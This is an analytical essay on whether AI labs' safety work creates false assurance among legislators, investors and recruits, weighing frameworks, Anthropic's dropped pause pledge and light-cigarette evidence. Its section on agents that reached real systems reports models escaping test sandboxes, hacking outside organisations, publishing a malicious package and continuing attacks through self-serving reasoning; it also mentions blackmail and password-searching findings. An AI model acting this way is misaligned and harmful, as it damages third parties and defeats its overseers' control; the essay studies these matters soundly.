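# False assurance as a deduction from the benefit of AI lab safety work

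## The argument that safety work can reassure more than it should

An AI lab's net effect on catastrophic risk is the difference between the chance of a catastrophe in the world as it is and the chance in a world where the lab did not exist or did not do some part of its work. Nobody can observe that second world, called the counterfactual, but people estimate the difference anyway because they have to decide whether to work for a lab, fund it, regulate it or defend it. Some insiders think the chance of a catastrophe is high. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a 25% chance in September 2025 that things go "really, really badly", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025). One lab can presumably change this probability only a little, so the change is usually measured in basis points, or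 hundredths of a percentage point.

In such an estimate, the harms are the extra competition the lab creates and whatever it does to speed up the technology, and the main benefit is its safety work. This work consists of the lab's published safety research, its safety framework (the written policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or limits), its evaluations of its own models, and its system cards (published reports on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic depends on this benefit more than most labs do, because it was founded on the argument that safety work at the frontier justifies being there. Amodei also counts the company's policy record in its favour, including help in passing transparency laws in California and New York.

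The false assurance objection concerns what people do, or stop doing, once they know that safety research exists, and it can grant that the research is good. Some critics instead dispute how good the research is. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), a forum writer gave the company's technical safety agendas "little to no weight" and argued that it had shortened timelines so much that nothing else it did could make up for it, while admitting that the analysis was not balanced.

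### An everyday case

Suppose a landlord fits one working smoke alarm in the kitchen of a three-storey house, and it reduces the tenant's chance of dying in a fire by 3 in 10,000. That reduction, calculated before anyone reacts to having the alarm, is its *direct benefit*. The tenant, who sleeps on the top floor beside an old electric heater, sees the alarm and stops worrying about fire. This confidence that someone is handling the risk is *assurance*. Some of it is justified, since the alarm works and kitchens do catch fire. The rest is *false assurance*, confidence that goes beyond the evidence. The tenant has false assurance even though the landlord told no lie, because an alarm two floors down gives no good reason to expect to wake in time if the heater catches fire.

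The tenant had meant to pay an electrician to check the heater but now does not. The electrician's visit is a *protective action*, a step that would lower the risk and that a reassured person may not take. If the visit would have cut the chance of death by 1 in 10,000, the alarm's benefit falls from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the difference is the *reassurance deduction*. If the visit would have cut the chance by 5 in 10,000, the house is more dangerous with the alarm than without it. There is no deduction if the tenant was never going to call an electrician, or if an older alarm in the hall had already reassured the tenant, however mistaken the tenant may be about the heater.

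Critics make the same case against AI labs, with legislators, voters, investors or a lab's own managers in place of the tenant, and a binding law or a delayed release in place of the electrician.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A lab's safety work lowers the risk that some audience perceives.
2. It lowers perceived risk by more than it lowers actual risk.
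3. The audience acts on the risk it perceives.
4. The protective actions that the audience then skips would have lowered actual risk.
5. Without this lab's work, the audience would have felt less safe than it does.

It follows that false assurance offsets some of the direct benefit of a lab's safety work. The premises don't settle how much, because each can hold to a large or small degree. If a lab's publications make a useful law one percentage point less likely to pass, and the law would have cut catastrophic risk by 100 basis points, the deduction is one basis point. That is small compared with a direct benefit of 20 basis points, but it would more than cancel a direct benefit of half a basis point. So a person can accept the argument as sound and still give the lab nearly full credit.

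Writers who support the argument propose mechanisms for its separate steps but offer very little measurement. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an unspoken belief among decision-makers that the people building AI must know how to make it safe. The companies, however, have said publicly that they regard aligning superhuman systems, or making them reliably pursue what people intend, as an unsolved problem. If the description is accurate, policymakers perceive less risk than the labs admit to. But it is one person's impression, and the belief could come from ordinary trust in engineers. Legislators who have never opened a system card may hold it just as firmly, in which case the fifth premise fails for them.

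*When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, argues that developers who think a system would kill them will not deploy it, because people do not want to die. On this view, fear of disaster already protects people, and research that calms the fear may lead developers to release a system they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

The fourth premise assumes that the lost regulation would have lowered risk, which Amodei gives a reason to doubt. He argues that laws written before the risks were clear had a high chance of imposing pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers, which is why Anthropic backed transparency rules first. He is an interested party, but if he is right about a particular bill, then a legislature that dropped it because it felt reassured gave up little, and the deduction for that bill is small even if the reassurance was entirely false.

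### From "safetywashing" to perceived safety

The argument developed on internet forums, and its early versions were about misleading publicity. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, began with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and, by the account Scholl relied on, many millions on television advertisements about it. Environmentalists call this greenwashing. Scholl expected the same to happen as AI alignment attracted money and attention, and proposed the word "safetywashing" for it. His example was a new company that trained models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

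Scholl's post, which introduced the term "safetywashing," is more careful than the term suggests. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do mild net good for the environment, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He did not spell out how safetywashing could reduce protective action, but a commenter did, writing that it would hinder attempts to put pressure on developers through politicians or the public, and would help some researchers live with their unease.

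Remmelt Ellen's post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) centred its case against working at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic on false assurance. The last of its four reasons was that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Replying to challenges in the comments, Ellen distinguished actual safety, meaning what the technology will in fact do to people, from perceived safety, meaning how safe people think it is, based mostly on what they hear from others. Ellen argued that labs need money, staff and public tolerance, and that outsiders will restrict a lab only if they perceive danger. Ellen concluded that a safety researcher inside a lab mainly raises perceived safety and so prevents restrictions that would have worked.

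This argument depends largely on a separate belief of Ellen's, that nobody can make open-ended, general-purpose systems safe at the rate companies are scaling them. If that is true, safety work has almost no direct benefit, all the assurance it gives is false, and a lab does net harm if even one restriction is skipped because of that assurance. A reader who thinks safety research achieves something would have to weigh the benefit against the harm again before accepting Ellen's conclusion.

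Replying under the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt took the claim to be that safety teams' output affects the perceived safety of the lab much more than its actual safety, and that this difference dominates the value of their work, making it negative at present. Ellen called this "a great summary". Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion makes sense given the premise, but he doubted the premise. He was more hopeful that AI control (methods for getting useful work out of untrusted models) would hold long enough for AI systems to take over crucial safety research. He also thought it valuable that the people building the technology work alongside people who worry about it.

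More unusually, he questioned whether good safety work raises perceived safety at all, since a team that monitors a model's dangerous capabilities well could alarm outsiders in good time. Ellen answered that having such a team is itself excellent marketing, because it shows clients and governments how powerful the product is. Cotton-Barratt added that investors and regulators can hardly tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one, so worse work would not worry them much more. Ellen called this "a fair argument" and promised to think about it.

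If outsiders respond to the existence of a safety team and cannot see how good its work is, the team provides roughly the same reassurance whatever the quality of that work. Better work then adds direct benefit but hardly any further reassurance. Someone estimating the value of one more able researcher at Anthropic should therefore deduct almost nothing for false assurance, while someone estimating the value of Anthropic having a visible safety programme at all may have to deduct a good deal.

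The argument also depends heavily on what would happen without the safety work. Derek Shiller, another commenter in the thread, asked whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Ellen wanted the labs to stop hiring for near-ceremonial safety roles and to tell the public bluntly that they were scaling recklessly, but conceded that they would not. So the realistic alternative to a lab with a good safety team is a lab with a poor one and the same publicity. A reply to the LessWrong copy of Ellen's post argued that if one person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less motivated will take it, and the safetywashing will go on, only "marginally less effectively". This point is weaker for a whole lab, because a company founded on safety may have raised the general level of reassurance in a way that no replacement would have.

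By 2026 the argument had spread from labs to outside evaluators of their models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wrote that people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that the situation is not urgent. The evidence is the writer's own experience, and the post ends by recommending ControlAI as a better use of the reader's money. The writer also reports that the technical results ControlAI now tends to use to support its warnings include Anthropic's findings on models that resort to blackmail. This complicates the general thesis, because here a lab's safety research raises perceived risk, the possibility Cotton-Barratt had in mind.

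### What the argument is not

*Safetywashing* means presenting a company or a piece of work as safer or more safety-directed than it is, whereas false assurance is a state of the audience. Forum writers still dispute whether safetywashing requires intent. False assurance does not, since even the most scrupulous paper can produce it in a reader who skims the abstract. A company can also exaggerate without anyone believing it. Proof that a lab oversold its work is therefore only weak evidence for a deduction, and the lab's sincerity does not rule one out.

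Researchers have since broadened the meaning of "safetywashing". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, apply it to benchmarks that their makers advertise as measures of safety although the scores mostly follow a model's general ability. *Safety Washing* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses it for the way current evaluation methods systematically overestimate language models' safety. This second sense is close to false assurance because it doesn't require anyone to deceive, but it covers only the error in the measurement, not whether a regulator believes the measurement and acts differently as a result.

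*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. It can be a correct response. A driver whose brakes really are better makes no mistake by going somewhat faster, trading part of the safety gain for a shorter journey. Likewise, a developer may release a model earlier because a new safeguard works. An estimate in basis points has to subtract the lost safety whether or not the extra risk is a mistake, because it measures only probability. The loss comes from false assurance only when the developer overrates the safeguard.

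A different argument against safety research often appears alongside this one and reaches the same conclusion. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), whose title uses forum shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that when research shows more safeguards are necessary but no law requires them, only careful labs adopt them, and those labs slow down. In this account, reckless labs keep going, attract the investment, use their stronger models to build the next ones, and end up in the lead. As an early sign, the post cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. Its author calls the premise that careful labs develop more slowly perhaps the weakest, and allows that investors or business customers may prefer a safe supplier.

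The race argument doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. The same harm would occur if a perfectly informed legislature failed to act, so an estimate of a lab's effect should count it separately from false assurance. The two arguments also imply opposite effects on the lab's own pace, since safety work slows a careful lab down in the race argument but speeds up releases where it reassures the lab's managers. A critic who deducts the full amount for both from Anthropic's benefit is therefore assuming that safety work both slows Anthropic down and speeds it up. The two arguments are consistent about regulation, because a law that bound every lab would remove the careful lab's handicap, and a reassured legislature may not pass such a law.

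## Establishing what the evidence supports

To call confidence false, one has to know how much confidence would be justified. Suppose the tenant with the kitchen smoke alarm feels 90% sure of waking in time if a fire starts, but someone who knew the alarm's range and the layout of the house would put the chance at 50%. That 50% is the *warranted confidence*, the probability that an informed reader with all the public evidence but no inside access could defend for a particular claim on a particular date. The tenant's other 40 percentage points are false assurance. A tenant who felt only 30% sure would have no false assurance and would be worrying more than the evidence justifies.

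For an AI lab, one can set this benchmark by taking its published claims one at a time.

1. Write down each claim in the framework or system card in a form that could turn out to be wrong. "We take safety seriously" could hardly be wrong, whereas "the test environment has no internet access" could be.
2. Find out what the company tested, and how likely the test was to reveal a problem if there was one.
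3. Find out who checked the result, how much they saw, and whether they could publish what they found.
4. Look up what happened afterwards.

The informed reader then estimates how likely the claim was to be true, given the evidence available when people relied on it. Later events help show whether the earlier reasons were good, but they can't change what a reader could have known at the time. One failure doesn't refute a claim that failures are rare, and a year without reported failures is weak evidence of safety if nobody was looking for them.

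### Promises and performance

A safety framework consists mostly of promises, so the confidence it justifies depends on how definite the promises are and whether outsiders could tell if the company broke one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. Each of the 780 scores comes with the passages that support it and the reasoning behind it.

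Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so it is hard to argue that the low scores only reflect what is currently possible. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unidentified dangers. The criteria asked for safeguards against loss of control, meaning AI systems escaping human direction, but companies typically described research they hoped to do.

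Anthropic's score of 34% measures its written commitments against a demanding standard, not the probability that its framework works. The researchers who chose that standard work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they list two limitations: a company's practice may not match its written commitments, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The study does support the conclusion that outsiders often can't predict from these documents what a company will do. Most of the companies attached phrases such as "may consider" to serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would have the final decision.

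The other question is whether companies do what they have promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's eight commitments of 2023, which covered subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, all scored at least 60%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

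These figures could be too low or too high. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, but the company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. One indicator required only that a company advance AI safety research, which a lab can satisfy with a small amount of it. Still, undisclosed compliance gives an outsider little reason for confidence, because the outsider cannot distinguish it from noncompliance. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action where a company has changed nothing, but they did not measure whether anyone was misled.

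Neither study measured how much risk the companies' policies remove, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the effectiveness of such policies as uncertain. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that the leading labs have a process for catastrophic risk, but much less sure that the process would change an expensive decision.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how a promise can lose value before anyone needs it. The first version, of September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models crossed thresholds of dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote then that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to comply, a passage PC Gamer quoted after the policy changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes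 the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that government action had been slow and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The post cited the research organisation RAND, which judges security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

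The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and it lags behind them. Neither promise covers the situation that worries most critics, a close race among careless developers. For other situations, the policy states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing.

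Suppose a reader in January 2026 wanted to know how likely Anthropic was to keep its old pledge and pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The pledge had to survive until that happened, the company had to recognise that it had happened, and its managers had to accept the cost of pausing. If the reader put these at 60%, 70% and 70%, each conditional on the ones before it, their estimate of the chance of a pause would be about 29%. Somebody who had seen only the headline and felt 90% sure would have had about 60 percentage points of false assurance. These inputs are illustrative, but the estimate comes near 90% only if all three are very high.

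A careful reader had reasons to doubt that the pledge would survive. Anthropic always described the policy as a living document and had already narrowed it. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it expanded the group of insiders that the level's security did not have to protect against. Anthropic's public history of the policy lists this as a minor revision, and the company said the threats in question did not call for that protection. That may be right, but the change still shows that the company could adjust a requirement at about the time it came into force.

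Telling when a model has crossed a safety threshold has also proved difficult. Anthropic had expected this to be clear, but reported in February 2026 that the science of evaluation couldn't give definite answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the study ended.

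The same difficulty returned in the autumn with AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2026 policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July the company specified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. On 5 November the evaluator METR published an investigation that drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

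Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR's comparison period isn't the one in the policy, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where it stood against the policy. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He said it did so because the details could help others go faster. So even with unusually good access, informed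 people could not settle in public whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The old pledge had some value while it lasted. Anthropic says the pledge pushed it to build classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. A legislator who counted on the classifiers got some benefit, but one who thought a binding rule less urgent because they expected a pause was relying on a promise that lasted about two and a half years.

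The new policy also provides more information, because Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and is heavily redacted, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. An informed reader should thus be less confident than before that Anthropic will stop, but more confident that it will describe the danger. Close followers seem to have adjusted already. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now regard labs' safety commitments in general as worthless, which is probably too harsh given the classifiers.

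### Agents that reached real systems

Containment is easier to check than a pledge about the future. Labs test their models' hacking skills in closed environments, usually with the ordinary safeguards switched off, and the tests are safe only if the environments are sealed. In July 2026 two labs discovered that some of their test environments had not been sealed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were exploiting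 security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI therefore had evidence against the containment claim before the breach, and outsiders had no access to it.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's environment had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The two victims Anthropic had managed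 to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. For any single run, then, the claim that the model would not break into a real system was very reliable. But if runs failed independently of one another, a programme of 50,000 would have only about a 12% chance of finishing without a break-in. They don't fail independently, since all six came from one partner's environments, so the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower. Still, a lab that runs hundreds of thousands of tests needs far better containment than one that runs a few dozen, and a reader can't tell from the phrase "isolated environment" which level of containment a lab has. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the environment itself, and that its monitoring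 had missed third-party evaluations especially.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of its July account of the incidents. In July, it had judged them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. It had also noted, with cautious optimism, that its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. By 9 September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed. It had then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

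Anthropic had also rerun the models from points in the middle of the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly continued when researchers made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The newest model, whose restraint had looked encouraging, continued the attack in most of its reruns. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

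In July, the first diagnosis rested on six weeks less work than the later one, no outsider had checked it, and Anthropic called it a current understanding open to revision. A reader who applied the fourfold procedure then might reasonably have given the "operational failure" account slightly better than even odds.

The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is also a test of an earlier outside review. When Anthropic released the model in February, its *System Card* (2026) described "a comprehensive alignment assessment". METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. METR mainly disagreed with the report because the model might recognise when it was being tested, which could weaken the assessment's results. It had also found minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that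 more remained undetected. After reviewing a revised version of the report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it was more confident of this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

At that point, Anthropic had held records since January of a break-in by an early version of the same model, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it. The break-in happened during a test with safeguards off, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the other incidents. But METR was right to suspect that there was more to find, and the case shows that a lack of known incidents proves little when nobody has searched for them.

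Later evidence was more consistent with other claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, argued that its models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own and misbehaved only in limited, context-dependent ways. The September assessment found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to avoid oversight. Anthropic made that assessment itself, however, and METR has begun an independent investigation of the incidents, separate from its work on research speed.

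### How much of the error belongs to readers

Anthropic could fairly object that it had published most of this. It says repeatedly in the policy that it can't guarantee its plans will succeed. Its earlier system cards reported biased reasoning and recklessness, including a model that talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business and another that searched a computer for users' passwords. In February 2026 the company wrote that its assessments of automated research were more subjective than it would like. Someone who reads these documents and still feels certain has made a mistake the lab tried to prevent.

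OpenAI makes the related defence that the tests put models in unusually bad conditions. According to CyberScoop, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the set-up and instructions of its public product. Anthropic similarly calculated that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. These are the companies' own tests, and one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Even so, the incidents are weaker evidence about the safety of a released model than about the safety of testing an unreleased one.

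Open disclosure reduces false assurance only in people who read it, and the deduction is the same whoever is at fault for the error. Suppose a legislator who has seen only a headline is 90% sure that Anthropic's pre-release tests would reveal severe recklessness, while a patient reader of the system cards would be 60% sure and one who had also studied METR's reviews would be 40% sure. Compared with that last reader, the legislator has 50 points of false assurance. Reading the cards would remove 30 of them, and the other 20 would remain because the lab was too confident in its own documents.

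That remainder is probably above zero for Anthropic. Its September assessment stated that "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us" that misalignment of this severity was present. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. The system cards described milder versions of the behaviour. The people who wrote them expected this type of behaviour but underestimated how far it would go, and a perfect reader would have done the same.

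The table gives rough judgements for the main claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's framework lets outsiders predict its hardest decisions | Stelling and colleagues found a best score of 34%, a median of 18% and much discretionary wording | Low |
| The largest labs keep their voluntary commitments | Wang and colleagues found scores of at least 60%, but little public evidence on the security of weights | Moderate for published work, low for security |
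| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | It dropped the general pledge in February 2026 and kept narrow conditional ones | About 30% in January 2026 on the illustrative figures, lower in a close race since then |
| Models under test cannot break into real systems | OpenAI and Anthropic both found break-ins in 2026 | High for one run, low for a programme of many thousands before the summer's repairs |
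| Pre-release tests reveal severe misbehaviour | METR doubted their sensitivity, and Anthropic later admitted a miss | Low to moderate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage | METR agreed, while calling several supporting claims weak | Fairly high, and not transferable to stronger models |

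## Identifying who is reassured and what they do differently

A legislator who is far too confident in a lab's tests causes damage only if that confidence changes what the legislator does or leaves undone. Estimating the harm from false assurance therefore requires identifying particular people and the decisions they face. A *channel* consists of an audience, a belief that the lab's safety work shifts, and a protective action that the audience becomes less likely to take as a result.

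### Which channels count

The deduction for a channel is how far the lab's work lowers the probability of the protective action, multiplied by how far that action would have lowered the probability of catastrophe. If either quantity is zero, the deduction is zero, however reassured the audience is.

Many plausible channels fail this test. Suppose a million subscribers to a chatbot become convinced that its maker has solved alignment. If none of them was thinking of cancelling, or if their cancelling would not have slowed the company, their mistake as customers adds nothing to catastrophic risk. The same goes for a pension fund that buys a lab's shares because of the lab's safety record, when another fund would have bought them at the same price. Reassurance can even reduce risk if it stops a step that would have made things worse, such as a bill that fits Amodei's complaint about premature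 laws.

### Five audiences

| Audience | Belief that shifts | Protective action at stake | Evidence that would reveal the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | The companies have the danger under control | Passing, strengthening or enforcing a binding law | Officials who backed a measure and dropped it after citing companies' voluntary work |
| Voters | Competent people are dealing with it | Making politicians pay for inaction | Experiments that show a lab's safety work to some respondents and not to others |
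| Customers and investors | This supplier is the safe choice | Withholding money, or attaching safety conditions to it | Contract terms, and changes in spending after a safety failure |
| Safety-minded recruits and donors | The lab is the best place for their work or money | Staffing or funding independent research, regulation or campaigns | What people with a lab offer would otherwise have done, and where donors' money went before and after |
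| Developers' own decision-makers | The safeguards are good enough for the next model | Delaying a release, stopping a training run or adding tests | Internal launch records, with the reasons that managers gave at the time |

A legislator who was always going to oppose a bill may cite a lab's safety framework as a respectable excuse, in which case the framework did not change the vote. A sponsor deleting a clause because companies already voluntarily do what it requires is much better evidence that reassurance changed a decision. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, describes a subtler possibility, though she has no data on how often it happens. On what she calls a cynical interpretation, industry leaders stress how dangerous AI is and how hard the problem is to solve so that they look like the only people who can solve it. Regulators then rely on them for guidance, and the industry gains influence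 over its own oversight while everything seems to be under control.

Voters influence catastrophic risk mostly through legislators, so making a separate deduction for each group can count the same loss twice. For example, someone might deduct one basis point because voters did not demand a law and another because legislators did not pass it. It is safer to make one deduction for the law and treat public opinion as one reason it became less likely.

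Customers respond to reassuring labels. In one American food-marketing survey, claims about animal welfare or natural ingredients made over half of consumers more inclined to buy meat, dairy products or eggs. But a customer who chooses an AI company for its safety reputation usually switches from another AI company, perhaps a more careless one. Even a large effect on sales could therefore raise or lower risk, depending on which company loses the customers.

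For recruits, the loss depends on the job they would otherwise have taken. A researcher who would have drafted legislation or tested models independently gave up protective action by joining a lab, but one who would have gone to an advertising company did not. The developers' own managers can decide a release in a single meeting, so a small shift in their confidence could matter more than a large shift among customers. Outsiders seldom see the records that would show such a shift.

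### When the decision comes

The same amount of false assurance can do more harm at some times than at others. Suppose a legislature is voting on an AI law that would cut catastrophic risk by 10 basis points for each year in force, and false assurance lowers the chance of passage by 5 percentage points. This adds half a basis point of expected risk if the legislature would pass a failed bill a year later, and two basis points if it would take four years.

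A mistaken belief does no harm if it is corrected before anyone acts on it. A legislator who voted in August 2026 based on Anthropic's July account of its models' break-ins would have relied on a diagnosis that the company largely withdrew on 9 September. A colleague voting in October could have read the correction. A correction comes too late if the decision can't be undone. For example, a company can't recall model weights it has published, whereas it can take a model off its own servers.

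Reassurance may keep an issue off the agenda, so an estimator who looks only at recorded decisions, such as votes, will miss the bills that nobody drafted.

### Light cigarettes, link by link

Low-tar or "light" cigarettes are a useful historical case because researchers measured the improvement, the beliefs and the behaviour separately. Tobacco companies introduced them in the 1960s for smokers who worried about their health, and they eventually took well over 80% of the American market. The improvement was real on the official test, in which a machine took a two-second puff of fixed size about once a minute. Tiny holes in the filter let in air that diluted the smoke. But smokers puffed harder and more often than the machine, or covered the holes with their fingers and lips. A National Cancer Institute monograph reports that some of this compensation appears immediately and that it grows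 as smokers adapt. Epidemiologists found little or no health benefit.

Kozlowski, Goldberg and colleagues (1998), in *Smokers' misperceptions of light and ultra-light cigarettes may keep them smoking*, telephoned a national sample of 788 daily smokers and found that fewer than 10% knew that one light cigarette could give as much tar as one regular. In another telephone survey, of 2,120 daily smokers in 1999, respondents on average rated lights 25% less risky than regulars and ultra-lights about a third less risky. Nearly all of this perceived reduction in risk was false assurance. Yet when interviewers asked the same people whether lights were safer, healthier or less likely to cause cancer, the average answer was "probably not true", so how reassured an audience appears can depend a good deal on the question.

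Showing that belief changes behaviour is harder. *Unique Features of the 2003 Tobacco Use Supplement* (Tindle, 2009) presented results from a large American survey that asked smokers whether they had ever switched to a lighter cigarette for at least six months, and why. The journal version, by Tindle and colleagues, covered 30,800 people who had smoked during the previous year, 38% of whom had switched at some time. Switchers were more likely to have tried to quit that year (51%, compared with 41% of those who had never switched). But among those who tried, only 9% of switchers had gone at least 90 days without smoking, compared with 17% of the others. Overall, 4.3% of switchers had quit, compared with 7.0% of people who had never switched.

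If switching caused the whole difference, it led to 27 fewer people quitting each year for every 1,000 who switched. After Tindle's team used regression to adjust for other differences measured in the survey, switchers' odds of quitting were still 46% lower. In an ABC News interview for *Switch to 'Light' Cigarettes Makes Quitting Tougher*, Tindle suggested that a supposedly healthier cigarette may resolve smokers' conflict between smoking and knowing its dangers.

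Regression can't adjust for what a survey didn't measure. Roan (2009), in *Light cigarettes may not help smokers quit*, pointed out that the switchers could be the people who find quitting hardest. Smokers of lights differ in other ways too. In a New Zealand survey, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* found that they smoked less than other smokers, were more likely to be planning to quit and were more confident that they could, although they were no more likely to have tried before.

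Tindle asked smokers why they had switched to light cigarettes, which offers a partial check on whether reassurance about health kept people smoking. If it did, the effect should have been clear among those who switched only to reduce harm. In Tindle's conference figures, that group's odds of quitting were 0.97 times those of people who never switched, no detectable difference. The odds ratio was 0.46 for those who switched only for flavour and 0.29 for those who switched only as a way to quit. The last figure could mean that lights took the place of quitting, or that people who had struggled to quit turned to lights. Only about 8% of switchers gave harm reduction as their sole reason, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

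Hyland, Hughes and colleagues (2003), in a paper whose title begins *Switching to lower tar cigarettes*, used a better order of events, first identifying smokers who moved to a lower tar category between 1989 and 1991 and then looking at later attempts to quit. The switchers wanted to quit more than other smokers did, but they were no more or less likely to try or to succeed. The same was true of smokers who believed that low-tar cigarettes were safer.

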